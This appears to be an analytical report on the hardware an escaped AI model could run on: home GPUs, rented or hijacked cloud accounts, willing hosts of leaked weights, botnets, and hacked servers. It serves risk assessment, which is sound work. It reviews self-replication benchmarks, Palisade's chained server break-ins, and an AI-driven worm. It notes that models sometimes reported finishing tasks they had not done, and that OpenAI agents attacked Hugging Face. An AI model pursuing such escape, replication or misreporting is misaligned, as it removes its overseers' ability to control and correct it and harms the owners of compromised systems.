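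Epoch's estimate also allowed for only about 8,000 tokens of text, which took 7.1 GB of memory in the kind of model it assumed. Epoch says some reasoning models use 20,000 tokens in an average answer. That would take 16 GB, and by the same formula the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would fall from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Newer designs have removed much of this problem. The current 27B Qwen models hold 100,000 tokens in less memory than Epoch allowed for 8,000.

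More recent measurements cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best proprietary models by four months on average since January. The gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October. A model that fits on a gaming card can't be better than the best open-weight model, so it must trail by at least as long on the same tests. Its lag is probably much longer, since the leading open-weight models now need a server with eight of the newest chips.

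In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), a practitioner who promotes running AI at home, forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, so the future model would have to match it with around a twentieth as many. The forecast is bold but fairly close to Epoch's trend.

### What quantisation costs

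Some of the fall in hardware comes from storing each parameter in fewer bits, which introduces rounding errors. The Hugging Face page *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-FP8*, where a user shares quantised versions of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model, gives an average relative error of 2.6% at 8 bits and between 9.5% and 11.2% at 4 bits. These errors in the stored parameters don't translate directly into wrong answers, because many small errors in different directions partly cancel out and the rest often have little effect on the model's output.

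Reasoning models are more vulnerable to compression errors, because they work through a problem in many steps and an early mistake can carry through to the end. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that heavy compression can make these models less accurate. It also reported that Moonshot addressed this in Kimi K2 Thinking by simulating the rounding from compression during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with it. Moonshot said the 4-bit version ran about twice as fast and kept its performance.

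Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in the same way. It reports that K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond and 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 94.1% and 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with mostly 4-bit weights can therefore come close to the frontier, at least when its developer has trained it for that precision. The loss in performance is harder to predict when someone else compresses a 16-bit model after training.

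Quantisation to 4 bits can cut the memory by a factor of four, but only once, and Kimi K3's 1.56 TB already includes that saving. Epoch notes that compressing further tends to reduce quality a lot. Another option is to remove some of the experts. The vLLM instructions list a Red Hat version of the large Qwen model that does this. It takes up 1.1 TB instead of 1.45 TB, but the instructions still recommend eight B300s for it.

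### The best models keep getting bigger

While last year's abilities get cheaper to run, the best open-weight models need more memory every year. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) described a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. K3, released a year later, had about three times as many of both. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that the previous leading Chinese models had 1.6 trillion parameters, and that another developer, MiniMax, was working on one with 2.7 trillion.

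Models are also producing more text for each task. Epoch found that the average length of an answer was growing 2.2 times a year for ordinary models and five times a year for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. At their maximum speeds for a 4-bit 27B model, the H100 takes 80 seconds to produce a 20,000-token answer and the desktop takes 45 minutes. An agent's job can involve up to 200 turns. If every turn needed an answer that long, the job would take about four and a half hours on the H100 and about six days on the desktop. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so an escaped model would compete with paying customers for the faster machines.

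Which trend matters more depends on what the escaped model would have to do. Some tasks stay equally difficult as better models come out, such as breaking into a poorly maintained server with a known security hole, so they take less hardware each year until someone patches the server. But if a copy had to compete, for example to outbid other freelancers or to stay hidden from a security team that has the newest models, it would have to keep up with the frontier, and a model small enough for a gaming card would be at least several months behind. Nearly all the machines that could run something closer to the frontier are in data centres.

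## Could it run in data centres?

Data centres run AI models for thousands of customers, so one more copy would not stand out much. An escaped model might stay on its developer's machines, rent servers elsewhere, take over someone's cloud account, buy its own chips, or spread through people who choose to host it. Money and the risk of being noticed would limit it more than engineering would.

### The developer's own machines

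A frontier model that stayed on its developer's machines would not need to transfer terabytes of data or pay for electricity. METR defines a "rogue deployment" as a group of agents running by themselves without any person's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small rogue deployments at that time but could not have made them highly robust.

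A larger deployment is easier to find. Each separate copy of a frontier model's weights would occupy several servers, and researchers who are short of chips have a reason to ask who is using those servers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. A deployment that the company was actively hunting for would depend on those weaker skills.

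METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July nearly fit METR's definition, although they were working inside test runs that OpenAI had started.

METR saw more of the companies' internal information than outside assessors usually do, but each company could redact non-public information about itself or drop out of the exercise without any public notice.

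### What renting costs

Outside the developer's own buildings, the simplest way to get a data-centre GPU is to rent one by the hour. In late November 2026 an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Newer chips cost more, at $6.88 for an H200, $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. A model's hourly rent is the price per chip multiplied by the number of chips it needs.

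| Model | Chips | Per hour | Per day | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 1 H100 | $2.95 | $71 | $2,100 |
| 122B at 8 bits | 2 H100s | $5.90 | $142 | $4,200 |
| Kimi K3 (about 4 bits) | 8 B300s | $87 | $2,080 | $62,500 |
| GPT-5.5 at 4 bits, if it has 9.7T parameters | 24 B300s | $260 | $6,250 | $187,500 |

The biggest cloud companies charge more. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a price list from Amazon's cloud business (AWS) that was due for an update in October 2026, gives $112.32 an hour for a server with eight B300s, 29% above the EconoTimes figure. For an H100, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) gives an AWS rate of $5.97 an hour, about twice the EconoTimes price. An example on AWS's own page uses a March 2025 rate of $3.93, so the price had risen by half in nineteen months.

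AWS charges the whole fee for these reservations when the customer books, so a model could not use one and then leave the bill unpaid. In AWS's example, reserving four servers with eight H100s each for two days cost $6,041.

For part of 2026, money alone was not enough to rent GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) described on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of GPU early in the year, and existing customers were unwilling to give theirs up. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. In a shortage like that, a new customer with no contract and no history is the most likely to go without.

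By the end of November, supply seems to have loosened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. The prices EconoTimes published that week fit less well with a general fall, since only the B300 got cheaper and the other three chips got more expensive. In any case, availability can change a lot within a few months, so a shortage is not a dependable defence.

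### Could a copy earn its rent?

To cover the rent on its chip, a copy of a 27B model would have to earn $71 a day, which is what a freelance programmer in a rich country might charge for an hour's work. Customers have little reason to pay an anonymous seller extra for the model's output, because anyone can rent the same chip and download the same open-weight model. The copy would have to sell finished work instead, to people willing to hire it.

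An escaped model would also pay more per token than a busy commercial host. At the theoretical speed limits for a 4-bit 27B model, an H100 produces about 850,000 tokens an hour for a single session, at a cost of $3.46 per million tokens. When twenty sessions share the chip, the cost falls to 33 cents per million.

Larger models would have much more trouble covering their costs. A copy of Kimi K3 would have to earn more than $2,000 a day while competing with established hosts that sell the same model's output to many customers. A stolen frontier model might do better, because nobody else could legally offer the same thing. But it would need perhaps $6,000 a day, and buyers might reasonably wonder where an unknown seller had found such a good model.

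Crime could pay better than freelancing, but it would bring victims, and victims complain to the provider whose servers attacked them.

### Opening an account

A model needs an account to rent computing power. Large cloud providers typically ask a new customer for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. They also tend to limit how many GPUs a new account can use until they have reviewed it, and large orders often go through a salesperson and a contract. The card is probably the most useful ordinary check, because the issuing bank has normally verified the holder's identity.

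Some companies go further and run a "know your customer" (KYC) check, in which the customer proves their identity with an official document. Banks have to do this. Cloud providers have mostly decided for themselves how much to ask, although governments have considered making the checks compulsory for them too.

Providers keep some control after a customer opens an account. They suspend customers who don't pay and investigate complaints that one of their machines is attacking someone. A copy that paid on time and drew no complaints would give them much less reason to investigate.

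Besides cloud companies, independent owners rent out GPUs directly to customers on decentralised marketplaces. Akash (2026), one such marketplace, reported average prices of $2.73 an hour for an H100 and $1.49 for an older 80 GB A100 at the start of November. An A100 can run a 27B model, and renting one there non-stop would cost roughly $1,070 a month.

These prices are close to the ordinary market's, so cost alone would be a weak reason to choose a decentralised market. A decentralised market differs for anyone trying to cut off a rogue AI because no single company owns all the machines, though each owner can still switch off their own. A single server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, well under half of what Kimi K3's weights occupy, so it could host only smaller models.

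### RepliBench

In 2025 the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tested the component skills a model would need to do all this by itself, using simulated cloud providers and payment services. Its four areas are obtaining weights, installing copies, acquiring resources and persistence (keeping access to machines and avoiding a return to human control).

The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the agent has to sign up for an AWS account, which includes simulated checks by email and text message. In another, it has to install a copy of itself on a network of machines, and the copy then has to do the same.

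*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, reported results for five leading models of the time. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model can score 50% with only about a 6.7% chance of success on each, since 1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5.

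In a simulation, a model can make ten attempts without consequences. With a real provider, a failed attempt can lead to a blocked account or a call from the fraud department, so a low success rate per attempt is a bigger handicap than it appears from the headline score. But a model with many providers to choose from could try again elsewhere.

The models did best when the task had a clear interface. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, rent a machine of a suitable size and send cryptocurrency. They could also get weights out past simple security and write programs that spread from one machine to another. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money.

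Every model failed the identity check, and the institute concluded that models without a human helper would face significant barriers in the ordinary financial system. The models also struggled with more realistic protections around weights and with setting up a copy that would keep running reliably. A model that can't get its weights out has nothing to run on a rented server, and one that can rent a server but can't keep itself running there would need someone to restart it.

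The benchmark results are much better evidence that a model can't replicate than that it can. If the institute has correctly identified what replication requires, a model that can't do some of the tasks probably can't replicate. A model that passed all of them would still have to do everything in sequence against real companies. Models may also have failed some tasks because they were unwilling to do them. They sometimes said they had finished a task without having done anything, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

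Later models have done considerably better on this kind of test. At the end of 2025 the institute reported a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. Palisade's 2026 replication experiments combined several of the steps. Agents may also be getting better at keeping a copy running, which they found difficult in 2025, since METR found in early 2026 that they could carry out engineering projects lasting days or weeks.

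The evidence on identity checks is older, because neither Palisade's tests nor the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 opened an email account involved a formal check. The institute expected scores on this part of RepliBench to improve substantially, because image generators had got better since it ran the test. Relying on the 2025 result now would be unwise, although real checks can be stricter than the simple one the institute simulated.

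### Accounts that belong to someone else

A model that couldn't open or pay for an account might use another customer's. People have stolen cloud computing for years, often to mine cryptocurrency. In December 2024 a Nebraska man pleaded guilty to a fraud in which he opened accounts with two cloud providers and left the bills unpaid, rather than hijacking other customers' accounts. According to US prosecutors, he took more than $3.5 million worth of computing over about eight months in 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency.

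Each dollar's worth of computing in that case produced less than 30 cents of cryptocurrency, so such mining makes sense only if someone else pays. Similarly, a rogue AI that earned less than the rent on its hardware could keep running on stolen computing long after an honest business would have closed.

More recently, criminals have begun to steal access to AI models, a practice security companies call "LLMjacking". They use stolen passwords or access keys to send requests to a model that the victim's company pays for. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) described thieves who intended to resell this access to other criminals. The researchers who found them calculated that, in the worst case, using Claude 2 up to the account's limits in several regions could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, though the article does not report that any company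 lost this much.

The practice has continued. Business Standard (2026) reported in August that a company's account with an AI provider is valuable by itself, so thieves may have little interest in the company's data. They can use the account for their own work or route other people's requests through it.

Stolen access of this kind would be of limited use to an escaped model because it works only for models the provider already hosts. To install its own weights, the escaped model would need an account with permission to rent enough GPUs.

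At November's prices, $46,000 a day would rent about 176 B300s, enough for 22 eight-GPU servers that could each hold a copy of Kimi K3. Few accounts would let a user start that many GPUs without asking the provider, so the account's limit is likely to matter more than the victim's budget.

How long a theft lasts depends a good deal on how its cost compares with the victim's normal spending. At the worst-case rate, the monthly bill would reach almost $1.4 million. Heavy use can also hit the account's limits, which stops the company's own staff from using the models and gives them an immediate reason to investigate. One H100 running a 27B model would add about $2,100 a month. A small firm would probably notice that on its next bill, if a spending alert hadn't already flagged it. A large company with a cloud bill in the millions might take longer to notice, but a copy of Kimi K3 would cost $62,500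 a month and be much harder to miss.

An escaped model that broke into the provider itself could bypass customers' accounts and bills. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review of companies that rent out GPUs, reproduces a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He expects that rogue agents will next try to take over one of the smaller GPU clouds, whose security he considers limited, to run more copies of themselves.

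### Buying the chips

A model with enough money could buy hardware instead of renting it. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a single H100 at $25,000 to $35,000 in July, not including a server. At $2.95 an hour, the same money would rent an H100 non-stop for 12 to 16 months. Buying would therefore save nothing in the first year, even before the cost of electricity and a building.

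The twenty H100s needed just to hold Kimi K3's weights would cost between $500,000 and $700,000. At full power they would draw 14 kilowatts, and the servers and cooling would add to that. This is a modest load for a small commercial building, but the building still needs an electrical connection that can supply it. The chips alone would use 336 kilowatt-hours a day, which would cost about $50 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

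A model that bought servers would also need people to accept the delivery, install the machines, connect them to power and the internet, and replace parts that failed. It might hire these people remotely without telling them what it was. A specialist data centre could supply both the space and the technicians, but it would want a contract with a named customer.

Each person or company involved might ask questions, would know where the machines were, and would leave records that investigators could follow. A copy on rented hardware can move when the provider closes its account, but a room full of purchased chips stays where it is until somebody physically moves it.

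In return, no cloud provider could inspect how the machines were used or suspend the owner's account for breaking its rules. For most rogue models, that would hardly justify the cost and exposure. It makes more sense if a human partner already has the premises and wants the model to keep running. That person could cut the power, so the model would count as rogue only if they could no longer bring themselves to do it.

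### People who would host it willingly

In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that a model might not need to rent, steal or buy hardware. He starts from the boxing problem, an old question in AI safety about whether an AI locked inside a computer could persuade its keeper to let it out. People who discussed this usually imagined an ordinary program that could copy itself to any machine it reached. Goedecke argues that today's frontier models are too big to do that. He guesses that Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty B300s, and says that somebody would notice if a model took over millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

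His guess is close to the 24 chips in the table for a model of GPT-5.5's estimated size. Renting twenty to thirty B300s would cost between $5,200 and $7,800 a day. But companies that specialise in inference compete to host strong new open-weight models, and users pay them for access. Goedecke argues that if an escaped model's weights became public and looked like an ordinary release, these companies would pay to run it of their own accord. Thousands of customers would share each copy, which would keep the cost per token low.

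An unfamiliar developer would not necessarily deter them. Goedecke points out that DeepSeek was relatively unknown before its first open-weight release. The model's real developer would probably recognise it soon, but by then other people would have copies. If the United States made hosting it illegal, he expects someone would host it elsewhere.

Goedecke concedes that getting the weights out is the difficult part. Releasing them publicly would make the theft obvious as soon as anyone identified the model, and large hosting companies would then risk being sued if they kept serving it. Hosts outside the reach of American courts might keep serving it, but they would need enough chips.

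A model hosted this way might not be free to do much. Its copies would work on whatever customers asked, inside harnesses the customers had set up, and would not remember escaping. Goedecke accepts this but says it would still count as an escape. He thinks the copies would tend to think like the original and could pursue similar ends while they worked, without coordinating. That requires the model to have fairly stable aims across very different tasks. He considers this plausible for future models, which he expects to be more opinionated and agentic.

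Kimi K3 is already in much the same position. Many companies can host it and its developer can't recall it, but nobody calls it a rogue AI for that reason. Each host can stop its own copies and each customer decides what theirs may do, so every copy is under human control, although no single person or company controls them all. Goedecke's scenario becomes dangerous if customers give the model wide access to their systems and it uses that access against them. He advises thinking twice before adopting a powerful new model from an unknown laboratory, and hosting companies could apply the same caution before offering one.

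Willing hosts would also lose interest eventually. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind, so free alternatives might catch up with a leaked frontier model in that time. People who had saved the weights would still have them, but a company paying for twenty or thirty B300s would want to use those GPUs for whichever model its customers wanted next.

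## Could it run on hacked servers and botnets?

An escaped model that couldn't rent or buy hardware, or find anyone willing to host it, might take over other people's machines. Criminals already control millions of hacked devices, but very few of these have enough memory to hold a useful model, and home internet connections are too slow for them to run one together at a practical speed. A hacked server with a data-centre GPU would be a much better host. In laboratory tests, agents have broken into such servers and started working copies there, but the researchers had supplied the servers and left them undefended.

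### What botnets consist of

A botnet is a large group of hacked devices that someone controls remotely without the owners' knowledge. Most are cheap household electronics. In March 2026, four botnets called Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad together included more than three million devices, mostly ones such as video recorders, webcams and Wi-Fi routers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Kimwolf alone had infected more than two million devices by January, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported that two-thirds of them were Android TV boxes.

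TV boxes also made up most of some other large botnets. Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) counted over 10 million devices in BADBOX 2.0, all running uncertified Android and infected with pre-installed malware. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in July that a botnet called Popa had at least two million devices. The newest large botnet is XCPE, with over 1.3 million TV boxes. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reported in November that the same malware had also infected karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices.

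An older botnet, 911 S5, consisted of more powerful machines. Its operator allegedly infected millions of home Windows computers from 2014 to 2022, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*.

Criminals use botnets mainly to flood websites with traffic until they stop working, to generate fake views of advertisements, and to relay other people's traffic so that it appears to come from an ordinary home. The operator of the 911 S5 botnet allegedly made about $99 million by renting out the connections of infected computers for relaying. The US government traced 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to those connections, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion.

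These jobs are easy to divide and need little from each device. Each device sends its own requests without waiting for the others, and if a tenth of them go offline, a flooding attack gets about a tenth weaker. Running a large language model is very different.

### Why a big botnet is not a big computer

Some of the largest figures for botnets count internet addresses instead of devices. Internet providers often reassign addresses, so one device can appear under several. SecurityWeek reported roughly 12 million addresses a week for Kimwolf, or about six for each of the two million devices in the estimate it quoted. The total of 19 million addresses for 911 S5 built up over eight years.

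The gap can be much wider. SocksEscort, a service that sold access to hacked routers, had offered about 369,000 addresses since 2020. In February 2026 it listed about 8,000 infected routers, around 2% as many, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware*. Address counts can also be too low, since all the devices in a home usually share one address. Adding up the counts for several botnets can double-count devices, because criminals sold one another access to the same ones.

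Even an exact count of devices would be a poor measure of how much computing they could do. Cheap TV boxes typically have between 1 and 4 GB of memory, and many routers and webcams have less than 1 GB. A 27B model compressed to 4 bits per parameter needs 14.6 GB before it processes any text. Ten million devices with 2 GB each therefore can't run even one copy unless they work together.

Their connections are also slow. The biggest attacks by Aisuru and the other three botnets reached about 30 terabits per second. If all three million devices had taken part equally, each would have sent only 10 megabits per second. At that speed, a device would need three hours to send a 27B model's 13.5 GB of weights.

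Households switch their devices off, unplug them and throw them away. They are also more likely to notice inference than the work botnets do now. A TV box can relay a stranger's traffic in the background for months, but inference would keep its processor and memory constantly busy, so the box would run hot and the picture might stutter. Home computers are more suitable because some have enough memory for a small model.

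### Splitting one model over the internet

A botnet can have a huge amount of memory in total, but it is hard to make that memory work as one machine. Two million devices with 2 GB each have 4,000 TB, enough to store the weights of Kimi K3 about 2,500 times.

A language model consists of layers that run in a fixed order, each working on the output of the one before. The usual way to divide a model over the internet is to give each machine a few consecutive layers. The first machine does its share of the arithmetic and sends an intermediate result to the second, which does the same, until the last machine produces a token. The first machine can't begin the next token until it knows the previous one. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes this as a strict sequential dependency. For a chain of n machines, the time per token is therefore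 roughly:

time per token = n × (calculation time per machine + delay per link)

Adding machines provides more memory but doesn't make a single stream of text any faster. Each extra machine adds another link, and so another delay.

If every device could spare 1 GB and messages took 50 milliseconds to travel between homes, a 27B model would need about 15 devices, and the delays alone would add up to 0.75 seconds per token. Kimi K3 would need 1,560 devices, and the delays would add up to 78 seconds per token, or more than 14 hours for a 500-word page. Even that is optimistic. Large models typically have around a hundred layers or fewer, so the devices would have to split individual layers between them, which takes far more messages.

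Reading long inputs is slow too. If a model passes on 10 kilobytes for each token of input, every link must carry 1 GB for a 100,000-token input. A home connection that uploads at 10 megabits per second would need over 13 minutes to send that.

Data centres also split large models across many chips, but their links are much faster. *PDD* (2026), a proposal for dividing inference between distant data centres, puts the delay between centres at tens to hundreds of times the delay within one. It treats even connections of up to 20 gigabits per second, 2,000 times the speed of the home line in the example, as a bottleneck.

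A long chain also breaks easily. If each device is available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all the devices in a chain of 15 are available at once 86% of the time. A chain of 1,560 would almost never have every device available, and even at 99.9% availability per device it would only about a fifth of the time. Software can keep spare devices ready and route around a failure, but the spares need copies of the same layers, which uses up some of the memory that made the botnet attractive.

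### Petals and its successors

Volunteers have run split models for several years, so we can compare these estimates with some real speeds. *Petals* (2022) introduced an open system in which people contribute their graphics cards over the internet. A user's program finds a chain of volunteers whose cards together hold all the model's layers, then sends its text through that chain.

The best-known example ran BLOOM-176B, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters that needs more than 350 GB of memory at 16-bit precision. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it ran at about one step per second on consumer hardware. A step normally produces one token.

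That is slow, but it is still faster than running the model on one small machine. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) found that, for models with more than 50 billion parameters, sending intermediate results over a slow network can be quicker than repeatedly loading layers from a computer's own memory or disk. A fast drive that reads 7 GB per second would take 50 seconds to load BLOOM's weights for each token.

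Newer systems have improved on Petals, but a chain of home machines would still be slow. Parallax cut the delay for the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of up to 2.6 compared with other decentralised systems. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents BloomBee, which produced up to 1.76 times as much text as Petals and a rival called Helix, with average delays up to 43% shorter. Even with the best of those gains, the BLOOM example would run at under two tokens per second. BloomBee's developers intend it for offline work, such as processing a batch of documents overnight, because delays over the internet are long.

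A chain suits offline work because it can process many jobs at once. While the second machine works on one job, the first can start on another, so total output can be reasonable even though each job is slow. An escaped model could use such a chain for tasks with no deadline, but a single agent would run very slowly on it. At one token per second, an agent that writes 300 tokens in each of 200 turns would spend almost 17 hours writing, compared with about 16 minutes on an H100 running a 27B model at full 16-bit precision.

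The volunteers in these projects also had proper graphics cards and wanted the system to work. A botnet of TV boxes would have much weaker hardware, and the boxes' owners would switch them off at random. Botnets seem more useful to a rogue AI as places to run its harness, or as relays that make its traffic look like it comes from a household, while the weights are on a better machine elsewhere.

### Palisade's replication tests

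The better machine could be a hacked server. In May 2026 Palisade Research published the most direct test so far of whether a model can break into a server and copy itself there. Air and colleagues gave an agent the address of a server running a web application in which they had planted one easily exploited security flaw. The agent had to get in, find login details that the application stored, take full control of the server, copy its own weights and harness there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered a request.

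Palisade made the test easier in several ways. The servers had none of the usual defences, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection software. The test applications also kept the underlying server's login details where an attacker could read them, which real applications rarely do.

Qwen3.6-27B had the best result among the open-weight models. It refused to take part in 11 of 59 runs. In the other 48, it took full control of the target 28 times and produced a working copy 16 times, a success rate of 33%. Palisade also tested Claude models, which had to install the 122B Qwen model instead of copying themselves because nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's weights.

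| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 (58%) | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 (100%) | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 (100%) | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 (97%) | 29 (81%) |

News coverage concentrated on the rise from 6% to 81% in nine months. The later models were much better at the system administration needed after taking control of the target: moving a 119 GB model, installing the software to run it and getting it to respond. Almost none of the rise came from better hacking, since Claude Opus 4 had already taken control of the target in every run. The tests therefore give good evidence of how well Claude can install a model, but little evidence of how it would do against a harder target.

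Palisade then tested whether the model could spread from one server to the next. It rented four machines from three cloud providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to a copy of the 27B model on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American server and started a copy there. That copy did the same to the Finnish server, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. Each server had a different flaw. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, without human help. Min reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

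If every copy had the same one-in-three chance of success, a chain of three copies would succeed about once in 27 tries. But a copy that failed could try again, so a low success rate would slow the spread more than stop it, at least until someone noticed the failed attempts.

All four machines in the chain had a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory because Palisade had rented them for the experiment. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and that finding ones a model could reach and break into is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They did not test whether a model could find such servers.

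If a fraction f of vulnerable servers can host the model, and an attempt on a suitable server succeeds with probability s, the model must attack 1/(f × s) servers on average for each new copy. Every server in Palisade's tests was suitable, so f was 1 and three attempts were enough. If, for illustration, only one vulnerable server in a thousand had the right GPU, the same model would need about 3,000 attempts. A model that could tell in advance which servers had GPUs would need far fewer.

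A model can run without a GPU. A large modern server with no GPU might read about 300 GB per second from its memory, enough for a 27B model at 4 bits to write up to 22 tokens per second. But the server would take a long time to process the files an agent has to read, and many servers on the internet are small rented ones with only a few gigabytes of memory, too little to hold that model.

### A worm with its own model

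A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so they stop spreading once people patch the flaws those attacks exploit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80 GB GPU.

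The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, built to resemble a company's mix of servers, workstations and smaller devices. Five of the 33 represented machines with GPUs. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and installed itself on 20.4. When given public information about three flaws disclosed after its model was trained, it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

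Most of these 20 or so copies were copies of the harness. A machine without a GPU ran the worm's program but sent its requests to a model on another machine, much as Claude Code does from a laptop. This lets a worm spread to devices too small to hold the weights, which makes botnet-style hardware useful to it. It also makes the group dependent on a few GPU machines. If defenders found and disconnected all of those, the remaining copies would have no model to use unless they could reach another one.

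To save hardware, Guan and colleagues served every request in the main runs from a shared pool of GPUs, even after the worm had taken over a machine that was supposed to have its own. Those runs therefore didn't test whether the worm could set up its own model. They tested this separately on machines with real GPUs, where the worm installed a working model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who started with one GPU.

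The worm also had a good deal of human help before it started. The model kept making mistakes when installing software, so the researchers built special tools for this. An escaped model would have to bring similar tools or write its own.

Even with that help, the worm needed about five days to reach half of the network, because each target took hundreds of requests to the model. WannaCry, a conventional worm from 2017, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days. Faster chips and better models should narrow the gap in speed, but for now defenders would have more time to respond to an AI worm than to a conventional one.

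### Do the experts' objections hold up?

The security experts who spoke to Live Science thought the alarm over Palisade's results was premature. They said that the targets had many deliberate vulnerabilities, that moving a model would create a lot of suspicious traffic, and that the strongest models are too big to copy themselves from machine to machine. The numbers support some of these points better than others.

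The targets were easy, as Palisade acknowledges. An older Claude model got into every one. Each machine on the worm's network had at least one known flaw, and the network had no security software or barriers between machines. Even there, only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control succeeded. Real networks mix a few vulnerable machines with many well-maintained ones, so success rates against them should be much lower.

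AI agents can break into real targets as well as practice ones. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, but hundreds of them took part, and they ran on large proprietary models. There is no comparable public case of a model small enough to run on one GPU breaking into a defended company and installing itself there. So the objection is strongest for these small models, which could spread most easily.

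How noticeable the traffic would be depends on the model's size and on who is watching. The article described moving hundreds of gigabytes, but Palisade's 122B model took up 119 GB, and a 27B model takes at most 54 GB. A small company might find an unexplained 50 GB transfer very odd, but companies that work with AI, which are also the ones with GPUs to steal, routinely move files of that size. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the open-weight model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the previous machine, so there was no large transfer between the two servers to notice.

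Suspicious traffic gives defenders a good opportunity to respond, but only if someone acts on it in time. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, from a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, and each of their copies took between 30 minutes and an hour to make. The AI worm didn't try to hide and left a consistent trail that monitoring software could pick up, yet it would have spread to half of its network in five days, half the median detection time.

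Size is the strongest of the three objections. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that something as powerful as Claude Mythos needs so many resources that it is not currently feasible for it to replicate itself. Palisade's servers had one or two 80 GB chips each, whereas Kimi K3 needs at least 20 and the largest proprietary models probably need more. An attacker could break into thousands of ordinary servers without finding one that could hold such a model. Watkins' claim holds for nearly every machine that criminals take over today, but it is too strong as a general claim, because large GPU clusters have room for such a model and connections fast enough to receive it.

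A powerful model could get around the limits of its own size by spreading a smaller model, as Claude Opus 4.6 in effect did when it installed Qwen. But the installed copies had only Qwen's abilities. Claude succeeded at the installation in 81% of runs, while the 122B Qwen model succeeded in only 19% at the same task on the same target. The spread would therefore slow down after the first step, unless the original model kept running somewhere and doing the hacking itself.

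## Could it run on household devices?

A good home PC can run a capable open-weight model at a useful speed. Phones and smart appliances are more numerous, but a model small enough to fit on one is probably too weak to spread by itself. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, 2026) describes running a larger model across 15 cheap TV boxes at less than half a token per second. Zhou and Freeman warned in October that small models might be only months away from copying themselves between such devices. Nobody has yet shown a small model doing this.

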